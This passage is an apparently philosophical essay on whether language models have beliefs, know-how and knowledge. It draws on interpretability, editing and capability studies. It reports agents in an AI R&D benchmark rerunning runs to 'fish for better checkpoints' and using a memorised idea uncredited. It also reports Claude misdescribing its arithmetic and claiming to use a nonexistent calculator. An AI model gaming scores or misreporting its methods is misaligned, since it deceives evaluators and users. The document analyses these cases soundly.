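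A model that fails to draw consequences from a fact may still store that fact separately. Ramsey and his co-authors allow that a man can believe his keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom. Reversal failures are harder to reconcile with propositional modularity, because "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" express the same proposition. If an edit can change the model's answer to one but not the other, it changes something smaller than a proposition. This seems to be a one-way link from a name to something the model associates with it.

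Ordinary training produces one-way links too. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. Models could name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed when asked who her son was. When the first sentence was in the prompt, models could usually reverse it, so the limitation concerns what training puts into the weights. This limitation is easy to miss with well-known facts because the training text states most of them in both orders. For those facts, a model may have learned two links where a person would count one piece of knowledge.

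All this assumes that an edit reveals where a fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) casts doubt on that, because edits to other layers worked about as well as edits to the layer that causal tracing picks out. An edit can work at a layer that the information only passes through, so its success does not show that the fact is stored there. An inserted fact may also be unlike the facts around it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the simple mathematical form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer was edited, and how the edited weights can reveal what kind of fact the edit concerned, such as a person's profession. The models in these experiments are small and old, with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, so the exact failure rates may not carry over to current models.

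### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues went further, proposing that a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, depends on a handful of units, which they called knowledge neurons. To find them, they measured how strongly each unit's activity affects the probability of the right answer. When they set the chosen units to zero, that probability fell, while other answers changed little.

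Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar, and it worked just as well. In BERT, an early language model, they found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the second to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear before plural nouns, so the unit seems to track which words occur together. Switching off such units also had little effect, changing the model's choice between a right and a wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. In Yao's tests on facts, the method changed the answer between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

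The small number of units is also weak evidence that a fact depends on only a few of them. In the version that Niu and his co-authors ran, the search adjusts its threshold until between two and five units are left, so it would report a handful even if the fact depended on many more. They conclude that the feed-forward parts store patterns of word use and not knowledge, which goes further than their evidence. A person's knowledge of capitals also depends partly on habits of wording, and nobody has a standard for how much a state may depend on wording before it stops being knowledge. But the results do count against the view that a network stores each fact separately in a few units.

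### Features and dictionaries

If single units are the wrong items, combinations of units might be the right ones. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds are such combinations. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction for one feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for any difference between the sum and the original activations, and also for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given text. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and choose its size in advance.

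In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2024, Anthropic researchers examined a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, their largest dictionary had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the entries seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them. One entry responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. The same entry sometimes responded to other bridges. Only a little over half of London's boroughs had their own entry.

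Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether such a dictionary could be canonical, which they define as unique, complete and made of units that do not divide further. To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Many of the added entries made the smaller dictionaries better at reproducing the layer's activations, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

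To find out whether the entries divide further, they trained another sparse autoencoder on them. An entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This can happen because training penalises the use of many entries at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. Training favours the larger dictionary, although its entries are less basic.

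Also in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, even when they differed only in the random numbers used to start training. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported that features can contain hidden mixtures of concepts and can duplicate one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined whether the method does better than random baselines.

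These findings are about a method, and a network could have one correct set of items that the method fails to find. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such a set exists, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. For some purposes it doesn't matter that the entries divide further. A chemist can list water among the contents of a bottle, even though water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. It also wouldn't matter much if two dictionaries divided the same material differently, as long as neither left anything out. Incompleteness is more serious, because someone who finds no entry for a London borough or a nerve agent cannot conclude that the model has no concept of it.

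Even a perfect dictionary of this kind would describe temporary activations, not standing beliefs, so the reply Ramsey and his co-authors gave their critics also applies here.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a position between storing each fact as a separate item and having nothing that deserves to be called belief. She takes this position from the philosopher Martin Davies. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but it may conform equally well to one about the shape of the pupils. Its behaviour on those pictures does not show which rule guides it, if either does.

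Davies calls the intermediate case tacit knowledge. A system has it when a family of related answers has a common cause inside the system, even if the system stores no statement of the rule. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to fifty differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It might have memorised fifty separate question-answer pairs. Or it might use one mechanism for all fifty answers and another for questions about the Brandenburg Gate. The network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is only in the second case. Researchers can tell the cases apart by interfering with the network, because changing a shared mechanism affects all fifty answers, while changing one memorised pair affects only one.

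Davies himself denied that networks with distributed storage can have tacit knowledge. He thought one mechanism could handle every question about coffee only if the questions shared some internal property that triggered it. In a distributed network, the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs slightly from the pattern in "drinking coffee", so the questions have no single pattern in common. According to Egan, he also held that anyone whose mind worked like this would not count as a believer, a view close to that of Ramsey and his co-authors.

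Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. Language models represent words with related meanings by similar lists of numbers, and similar lists can activate the same mechanism. As evidence that they do, she cites the editing experiments of Meng and his co-authors. One change to the weights altered the answers to many rewordings of a question and left most other answers alone, as we would expect if the answers had a common cause. She calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to rewordings and sometimes changed other answers, causal tracing may point to the wrong layer, and the common cause could extend over several layers. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the full sense, which may require concepts and beliefs.

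Work by Niu and his colleagues also suggests that a common cause may cover a smaller family of answers than its label implies. The mechanism that Meng's edits reach seems to handle questions that name the Eiffel Tower and ask where it is, but not questions that name a city and ask for its tower. Labeling the mechanism "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" therefore overstates the range of questions it handles.

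### What an inventory could list

If Budding is right, an inventory could have one entry for each common cause of a group of answers. Each entry would describe a mechanism by the answers it produces and the range of questions it covers, rather than quote a sentence from the network. The entry for the Eiffel Tower might record that the model answers "Paris" when asked where the tower is, that this holds for nearly all rewordings, and that questions starting from Paris depend on something else. Canada's capital would probably need two entries, one under "Canada" and one under "Ottawa".

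Such entries would be more informative than a list of correct answers, because researchers could use them to predict what happens to a whole family of answers when someone changes the model. They would also take a lot of work to produce. As Chalmers points out, causal tracing works on one fact at a time, needs many runs for each, and cannot find a fact that nobody thought to test. Researchers have to decide which questions belong to the family before they look for a common cause, and someone who had never heard of the Eiffel Tower would have no reason to group those fifty questions together.

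## Is knowing how to do something a separate kind of knowledge?

If a model answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, we can record that as a fact the model has. But people also use language models to translate letters, repair programs and add up figures, and it is not obvious which facts a model must know to do these things well. If knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true, there must be such facts, but if it is separate, a complete list of the facts a model knows could leave out much of what makes the model useful or dangerous.

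### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, whose remarks on belief inspired dispositionalism, attacked the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain truths, which he called the "intellectualist legend". He pointed out that nobody could turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one just by telling him truths.

His most famous argument is a regress. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* uses three assumptions:

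- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- To use their knowledge of a proposition, a person must consider that proposition.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. On the first assumption, her know-how is knowledge of a proposition, so to use it she must consider that proposition. But she also needs to know how to consider a proposition, which means considering a second one, then a third, and so on without end. She could never start cooking. Ryle rejected the first assumption for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he summed up the argument by saying that know-how is logically prior to know-that.

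Ryle's opponents reject the other two premises of his regress argument. Carl Ginet observed that people leaving a room turn the doorknob without formulating the thought that this will open the door, although they know it will. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson added that only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. Similarly, a driver who brakes at a red light may consider the proposition that the light is red without intending to, so considering it requires no further know-how and the regress stops.

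Brian Weatherson's version is harder to dismiss. People can be good or bad at using what they know. Someone who is good at it, for instance, thinks of the right maxim at the right moment. This seems to take know-how even when it is not deliberate, and if that know-how is itself know-that, the person must use it well too. Intellectualists can reply that a well-chosen maxim may be evidence of know-how even if know-how did not guide the choice, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age without being guided by it.

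Ryle also borrowed a story from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and further sentences of the same kind do not help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to reason in accordance with it.

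A developer who keeps adding rules to a chatbot's hidden prompt may end up in the teacher's position. Each new rule gives the network more text to process, but no rule can do the processing. At some point the weights have to turn the text into a next token without further instructions. An intellectualist can accept this but deny that the last step is knowledge, since nobody says people know how to make their neurons fire.

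### Knowing that something is a way to do it

Stanley and Williamson proposed in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. On this view, know-how is ordinary factual knowledge about a method.

The usual counterexample is a swimming lesson. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows that this is a way to swim, but he still can't swim.

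Many intellectualists answer that the beginner knows the proposition only by observation, whereas a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it is know-how under another name. Stanley later tried to do without it, suggesting that the beginner knows only how he could swim after training, while know-how requires knowing how one can swim in one's present physical state. Ephraim Glick objects with the example of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. Because her body has not changed, she can learn how she is able to swim right now by watching a recording of herself from the day before, but she would still drown.

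Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical modes of presentation less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can carry out. Someone who represents a task in this way has instructions they can follow for every part of it, and so can do the whole task.

Pavese's idea suits language models rather well. A model might describe long multiplication correctly and still fail to multiply two large numbers when it has to answer immediately. Its description breaks the task into operations that it can perform if it is allowed to write out its working, but not otherwise.

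### Knowing that as a kind of knowing how

In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington instead reduce knowing that to knowing how. They argue that to know a fact is to know how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, use the representation to guide action when necessary, and store traces of it. On this view, knowing that there is beer in the fridge would be a skill, or a bundle of skills, of which saying "There's beer in the fridge" is only one.

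They base this on how brains work. Nervous systems build internal models of the body and its surroundings and use them to control behaviour. The parts of such a model correspond to parts of the world and can respond to signals from them, but can also operate without those signals. For example, the visual system fills in the eye's blind spot, where the optic nerve passes through the retina, by extrapolating from what surrounds it. An animal with a suitable internal model knows things about its environment without language. People can also put much of what they know into words, which on this account takes the further skill of moving back and forth between the internal model and a sentence.

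Piccinini and Hetherington confine their argument to the basic empirical knowledge that most animals have, and how far the argument extends to language models is unclear. A text-only model receives no signals from the Eiffel Tower, only from what people have written about it. If text is enough for this kind of knowledge, their view neatly describes the one-way links that training produces. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, but cannot name her son when given her name, has some of the skills that make up knowing who she is and lacks another.

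The three positions lead to different expectations about models:

- If Ryle is right, know-how and know-that can come apart in both directions. A model could state every relevant truth about a task and do it badly, or do it well and say nothing true about how.
- If Stanley and Williamson are right, a model that knows how to do a task has a state that represents some way of doing it as a way of doing it. The model may be unable to put this into words.
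- If Piccinini and Hetherington are right, a model that recites a fact but cannot act on it does not fully know the fact.

The intellectualist's position is the hardest to test. If a model states the relevant truths but fails at the task, an intellectualist can always say that it does not represent those truths practically. This claim is testable only if someone can describe what a practical representation would look like inside a network without referring to whether the model succeeds at the task.

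### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of the computations inside one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced two parallel paths that the model used to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, they gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance.

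Claude 3.5 Haiku's path for last digits is exact, and it works for any pair of numbers with those endings. In a video quoted in *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), the physicist undersells the model's method when she dismisses it as free-associating numbers until the right one turns up. People also give false accounts of their own methods. Most English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", but many would invent a bad rule if asked why.

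This result is consistent with Ryle's view. Claude has true beliefs, or something like them, about how to carry a 1, but they seem to play no part in how it does this sum. It gets the answer through a mechanism that it does not describe. Broersen's chess-playing chatbots had the opposite problem, because they recited the rules correctly and then broke them.

An intellectualist can say that Claude knows a way to add 36 and 59, by combining an estimate with a last digit, and is wrong about which way it used. Stanley and Williamson's definition doesn't require people to be able to report their methods. But it does require knowledge about the method, and the states that the researchers found are about numbers. One stands for a sum of roughly 92 and another for a final 5. The study identified no state that represents this procedure as a way to add. On Pavese's version, the two paths might themselves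 count as the practical representation, because they break the task into steps that the network can perform. The two sides were already arguing about whether a system also represents a procedure that it merely runs before anyone looked inside a model.

A model's account of its own method may still be accurate for some calculations, though false for others. In another part of the study, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 and worked it out from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and appears to have guessed.

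A third example separates doing from knowing even more sharply. The researchers asked Claude to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb". Claude wrote the word correctly, but its internal states for the separate letters each made their own letter more likely and never combined into one for the whole word. Claude could therefore spell the word without first representing which word it was.

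### Knowing about a method without matching it

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes a more demanding case, a test of whether AI agents can invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access, and was told to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

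The human technique came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The usual methods for training a model on programming problems use only whether each attempt succeeded, although the computer often also produces an error message that explains what went wrong. The new technique has the model process its attempt again with that message included, then trains it towards making the resulting better predictions without the message.

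OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous assessment, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for its method slowing down training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The two models failed to discover the technique, which is different from knowing about it and being unable to do it.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more relevant results. Their training data probably included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of the technique, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't either when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.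 Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

This looks like Ryle's stupid player, who has all the right information and still plays badly, but the models may have lacked some of the information. Research papers leave out a great deal, such as which settings the researchers tried and abandoned, and a half-remembered paper leaves out more. An intellectualist could say that the models lacked propositions that a long enough set of notes would have supplied, such as that the technique needs a certain setting on this system.

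The instructions also complicate matters because they asked for a novel technique, which gave a model that recognised the published one a reason not to copy it faithfully. A cleaner test would tell the model to reproduce the technique exactly and give it more detail in stages, starting with the paper, then the authors' settings, then their laboratory notes. If the model caught up at some stage, the missing knowledge could at least be written down. If it never did, even with everything the original team could put into words, Ryle's view would look stronger. Fable 5.1's decision to give up might be the hardest problem to fix with added detail, because Weatherson's regress is about judgements like when a run of bad results means that an idea is wrong.

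### What trying means for a model

Both cases raise the question of when a failure counts against an ability. Harding and Sharadin propose, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that a model can do, roughly, whatever it would reliably succeed at if it tried. They adapt this from a long tradition of analysing human abilities.

The running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin might fail because the room is dark, which doesn't mean he lacks the ability. He might also succeed without having it, perhaps because he has memorised the labels of the vases in the test, or because he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries all happen to be in worse condition. Saying that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds in some conditions accounts for the dark room but not the memorised labels. The reference to trying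 is meant to account for both.

Harding and Sharadin do not assume that a model has a will or intentions. A model "tries" to do a task, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This resembles interpretationism, though they want only a usable test. They propose two conditions:

1. The output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task.
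2. The output stays the same when the tester changes something that does not matter.

Suppose a user writes "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the user instead writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model again answers 57, but it would do so even if the first number were 24. It is trying to follow the instruction, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. To test whether a model has an ability, a tester should vary the prompts and settings, discard the answers on which the model was not trying to do the task, and check whether it reliably succeeds on the rest in at least one set of conditions.

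By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers if its answers depend on the numbers and not the wording, whatever it says about carrying the 1. Harding and Sharadin allow that someone using a shortcut can have the ability if the shortcut always gives the right answer. BERT, an early language model, used a shortcut that failed on unfamiliar cases. It did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others partly by checking how many words they shared, and it did worse when researchers wrote examples where this didn't work.

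The analysis also changes how the Epoch results should be interpreted. Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Those runs are best explained as attempts to get a high score rather than to find a better technique, so they don't count as failed attempts at invention. A fair judgement of what the models can do would rest on the remaining experiments, and there may be too few of those to support a firm conclusion.

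Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant details to vary. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that would always produce the same output, so researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart. The required reliability also depends on the task. A security team would want to know about a model that produces a working attack plan, even if it succeeds only once in a hundred tries.

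A deeper problem arises if a model never tries. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest solving this with an idea from work on human abilities, that a person can do something if some action actually available to her would result in her doing it. For a text-only model, how available an action is depends on how probable the relevant outputs are, so an output with practically no chance of appearing would not count.

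### Revealing a skill or adding one

Developers often train a model further and find that it can do something new. The training might have taught it the skill, or only made it use a skill it already had. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its design and weights, so strictly speaking further training produces a second model, and the skill belongs to that one. But they add that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the first model already had the skill. The amount of computing needed could measure how hard the skill was to bring out.

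Their distinction between trying and succeeding gives a more precise answer. Training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. They point out that this training changes the weights relatively little, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that clever prompts get around it. Prompts can also affect either trying or succeeding. A few worked examples get a model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting.

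Comparing what the training examples contain with what the model can do afterwards can also help show what it had already learned. If a model translates well into Swahili after training on a hundred short sentences, the thousands of words it now uses cannot have come from those sentences. It must have learned them earlier, and the training showed it when to use them. If it had needed ten million sentences, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether it learned the words before or during that training.

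Some training both draws out an ability the model already has and teaches it something new. The technique in Epoch's test relies on a model's existing ability to judge its own attempt better after seeing the error message. To that extent, the training makes that ability available in conditions where it did not show before. But the error messages also give the model new information about the problems, so the trained model may know things the untrained one did not.

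### Lists of abilities

If know-how reduces to know-that, someone compiling an inventory of a model's knowledge could list its skills as propositions, though some of the entries would be strange. Claude's entry for addition might state that a certain combination of an estimate and a last digit is a way to add two numbers. Another model could have this sentence in its training text and be no better at sums, just as the beginner learned nothing useful by looking at the swimmer. The entry would state what Claude knows but omit the practical form in which Claude knows it.

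On Piccinini and Hetherington's view, everything in the inventory would be a skill, even the entries written as facts. If Ryle is right, a list of facts leaves out know-how, so the inventory also needs a separate list of abilities.

Anyone making that second list has to decide what counts as one ability. "Can add", "can add two-digit numbers" and "can add two-digit numbers in Portuguese" might be one entry or three. Epoch AI faced this problem when it listed the tasks involved in AI research. Its first version, based on published work and brainstorming, had six categories and more than sixty tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. Epoch AI asked readers to report errors and missing tasks. Another team could divide the same work into twenty tasks or six hundred, and the share of tasks that AI can do would change even if no model had improved.

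Each entry would also need a standard of success and a set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin working for an auctioneer who shows him only vases he has seen before. He can detect forgeries in that job and perhaps nowhere else, so whether "detects forgeries" belongs on his list depends on where he will work.

Knowing how to do each part of a task does not always amount to knowing how to do the whole. Someone listing Claude's abilities could correctly include one entry for estimating the size of a sum and another for finding its last digit. But neither entry would cover Claude's ability to combine the two to get an exact answer, such as 95.

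## What would make a model's true belief count as knowledge?

Whichever theory of belief is right, a model's belief could be true without being knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what such a belief lacks, and some doubt that knowledge is belief plus a further condition.

### Two ways of being right by luck

A user asks a model when the iron bridge in a small village opened. Nothing in the model's training text mentions the bridge. The model answers 1887, because many iron bridges in the region date from the 1880s, and uses the date again when helping the user write a leaflet. The date happens to be correct. The model has a true quasi-belief about the bridge, and perhaps a true belief, but it does not know when the bridge opened. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a hallucination as an output that the evidence does not support, so an answer like this one can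 be a hallucination even though it is true.

The traditional definition of knowledge excludes lucky guesses by adding a third condition to truth and belief. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives, a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if:

- p is true;
- S believes that p;
- S is justified in believing that p.

Edmund Gettier argued in a 1963 paper that these conditions are not enough, and philosophers now call counterexamples like his Gettier cases. In a well-known one, a woman looks at a clock that has always kept good time and reads three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet she does not know what time it is.

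A model's fixed weights can resemble the stopped clock. Suppose a model finishes training in 2024, and its training text includes a museum's website that names Ana Ruiz as the director. Ruiz resigns in 2025. Her successor does badly, and in 2026 the trustees persuade her to come back. A user then asks who runs the museum, and the model, which has no access to the web, says that Ruiz does. The answer is true, and the model learned it from an excellent source, but the answer is true only because the successor failed.

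### Justification, reliability and safety

Some philosophers respond to Gettier by setting a stricter standard for justification, for example that a belief must not depend on a false assumption. The woman assumes the clock is running, and the model answers as if Ruiz had never left.

It is not obvious what would count as justification for a model. If justification means being able to give reasons, a model can nearly always produce some, but they may not be the reasons for its answer. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 was a good justification for 95, but carrying the 1 played no part in its calculation. If justification means having had good evidence, a model's training text might count, even though the model usually cannot say which page it learned something from. People often cannot name their sources either, and most who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten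 who told them.

Reliabilists judge a belief by how it was formed, not by whether the believer can defend it. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if it was formed by a process that usually produces true beliefs. An example in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) shows the appeal of this view. A laboratory with calibrated instruments reports that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A model with only text to go on writes the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same meaning in both cases and may be true in both, but only the laboratory's procedure would have given a different number if the amount of lead had been different.

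Whether a process is reliable depends on how broadly someone describes it, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. "Answering questions about bridges" might be a reliable process for a model, since most people ask about famous bridges, while "answering questions about village bridges" is not. Both descriptions fit the process that produced the date 1887 for a village bridge. A tester who reports that a model is 95% reliable has chosen one description of the process by choosing which questions to ask.

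Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, hold that knowledge requires a safe belief, one that could not easily have been false. A belief is safe if it is true in nearly all similar situations in which the believer forms it in the same way. The answer about Ruiz is unsafe because the trustees could easily have hired someone else. A model that searches the web and happens to open the one accurate page among fifty fake ones also has an unsafe belief, even though the page is reliable.

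Safety applies fairly literally to language models because their answers are sampled. If a model names the right year in 60 out of 100 regenerated answers and various wrong years in the rest, any one of its right answers could easily have been wrong. Rewording the question is another way to test safety. Millière and Buckner note that superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that some of its earlier successes were unsafe.

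The definition needs to be changed for mathematics. The sum of 36 and 59 is necessarily 95, so even a wild guess of 95 could not have been false. Defenders of safety therefore also ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else. Guessing would soon give a wrong answer to another sum, whereas the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku would usually give the right one.

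### Knowledge as a basic state of mind

All these proposals treat knowledge as belief plus something else. Timothy Williamson thinks they explain knowledge and belief in the wrong order. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* explains that he takes philosophers' repeated failure to find a definition of knowledge without counterexamples as evidence that belief is not an ingredient of knowledge.

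On the standard view, knowing combines a state of mind, believing, with a fact outside the mind. Williamson holds that knowing is merely a state of mind. We learn what a mental state is from examples such as believing and desiring, and he argues that knowing is so similar to these that we should expect it to be one too. Unlike believing, knowing is factive, meaning that nobody can know a proposition unless it is true. As Williamson (2015) points out in *Knowledge and belief*, people once believed that the Earth was flat and believed that they knew it, but they did not know it, because it was not flat.

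According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson also uses the idea of safety, but to describe the structure of knowledge rather than to define knowledge.

Even if knowing is a mental state, on Williamson's account researchers could not find it just by looking inside a model, because the state is, in the words of an abstract of his *Précis of Knowledge and its limits* (2005), "sensitive to the knower's environment". Two identical copies of a model could therefore differ in what they know if a museum had a different director in each copy's surroundings. People who think that a mind consists only of what is inside the head find this hard to accept for humans, and would find it at least as hard to accept for software.

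### Turning definitions into tests

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could test on a language model. For the proposition that platypuses are mammals, the definitions and their tests come to roughly this:

- True belief. A few philosophers, such as Crispin Sartwell, think that true belief is enough if the believer holds it coherently. A tester would ask about platypuses in several ways, and would also ask about things that follow, such as whether platypuses produce milk.
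- Justified true belief. The model also needs grounds for the belief, so the tester must find out what supports its answer.
- A basic kind of state, following Williamson. The tester looks for a part of the model that holds its knowledge.
- Intellectual virtue, following Linda Zagzebski. The belief must come from a good way of forming beliefs, so the tester looks at how the model arrived at its answer, and whether it used a shortcut.
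- Predictive success. The belief must help the model make correct predictions, so the tester looks at how well it does on tasks where the fact matters.

Anyone with a chat window can try the test for true belief, but the tests for a basic state and for virtue require looking at the model's internal mechanism. Fierro and colleagues left the truth requirement out of their formal version of Williamson's view, which changes it a good deal. It could be worth finding a part of the network that stores what the model treats as settled, but that part could contain falsehoods, which Williamson would not call knowledge.

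Fierro and colleagues also find gaps and inconsistencies in how language model researchers use the word "knowledge". They surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether language models can really know things. A survey cannot show which definition is right. But different definitions can make people seem to disagree about a model when they do not. A computer scientist who says that a model knows platypuses are mammals may mean only that it answers correctly and consistently. A philosopher who denies that the model knows this may agree that it answers that way, but mean that it has no justification.

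### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul suggest that models have a different kind of knowledge from ours. They call it instrumental knowledge, which is knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. To predict text well, a model has to work out what sort of task the text contains and adjust its predictions to suit. "TL;DR", for instance, signals that a summary will follow. Yildirim and Paul think a system might learn to translate in this way with little or no knowledge of what the sentences are about.

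People also have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. They know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they have a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of things, including how objects move when pushed. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times which was easier, and it answered correctly every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere in eight out of ten tries. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works for common wordings but fails for rarer ones.

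These two questions show how the distinction could matter in practice. Someone with a world model of balls and boxes would not be confused by the word "sphere". Under a safety condition, GPT-4's ten right answers look less like knowledge given how it handled the same problem in different words. Two questions to a 2023 model are not much evidence, though, and a newer model might answer both correctly.

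Yildirim and Paul think that a model with instrumental knowledge could also have worldly knowledge. A network too small to memorise its training text has to compress it, and one good way to compress descriptions of the world is to represent what produced them. Othello-GPT seems to have done this with its board. The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. In one study they cite, the similarities between colours inside language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive, even though colour is a simple subject that people write about often. Yildirim and Paul expect training to produce a world model only as detailed as common tasks require. For example, predicting whether spilled water will run left or right takes less detail than predicting its exact path.

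Paul has since proposed a distinct concept of model knowledge, in a taxonomy of knowledge ranging from worms to machines. Having a separate concept for models has some of the appeal of Chalmers's quasi-belief, but it would not necessarily make knowledge easier to certify. Instrumental knowledge, as Yildirim and Paul define it, must still be of true propositions.

### Can predicting text produce knowledge?

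In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. They argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic; the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. They also think prediction is the wrong starting point. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red, can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them or what would change the sequence. In their view, humans learn about causes by acting to get what they want, and a language model takes no actions of its own.

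Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, are also sceptical, because they think models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised an older version of the worry by imagining an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to predict the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen either island, so Bender and Koller think its replies have no connection with what the islanders are talking about.

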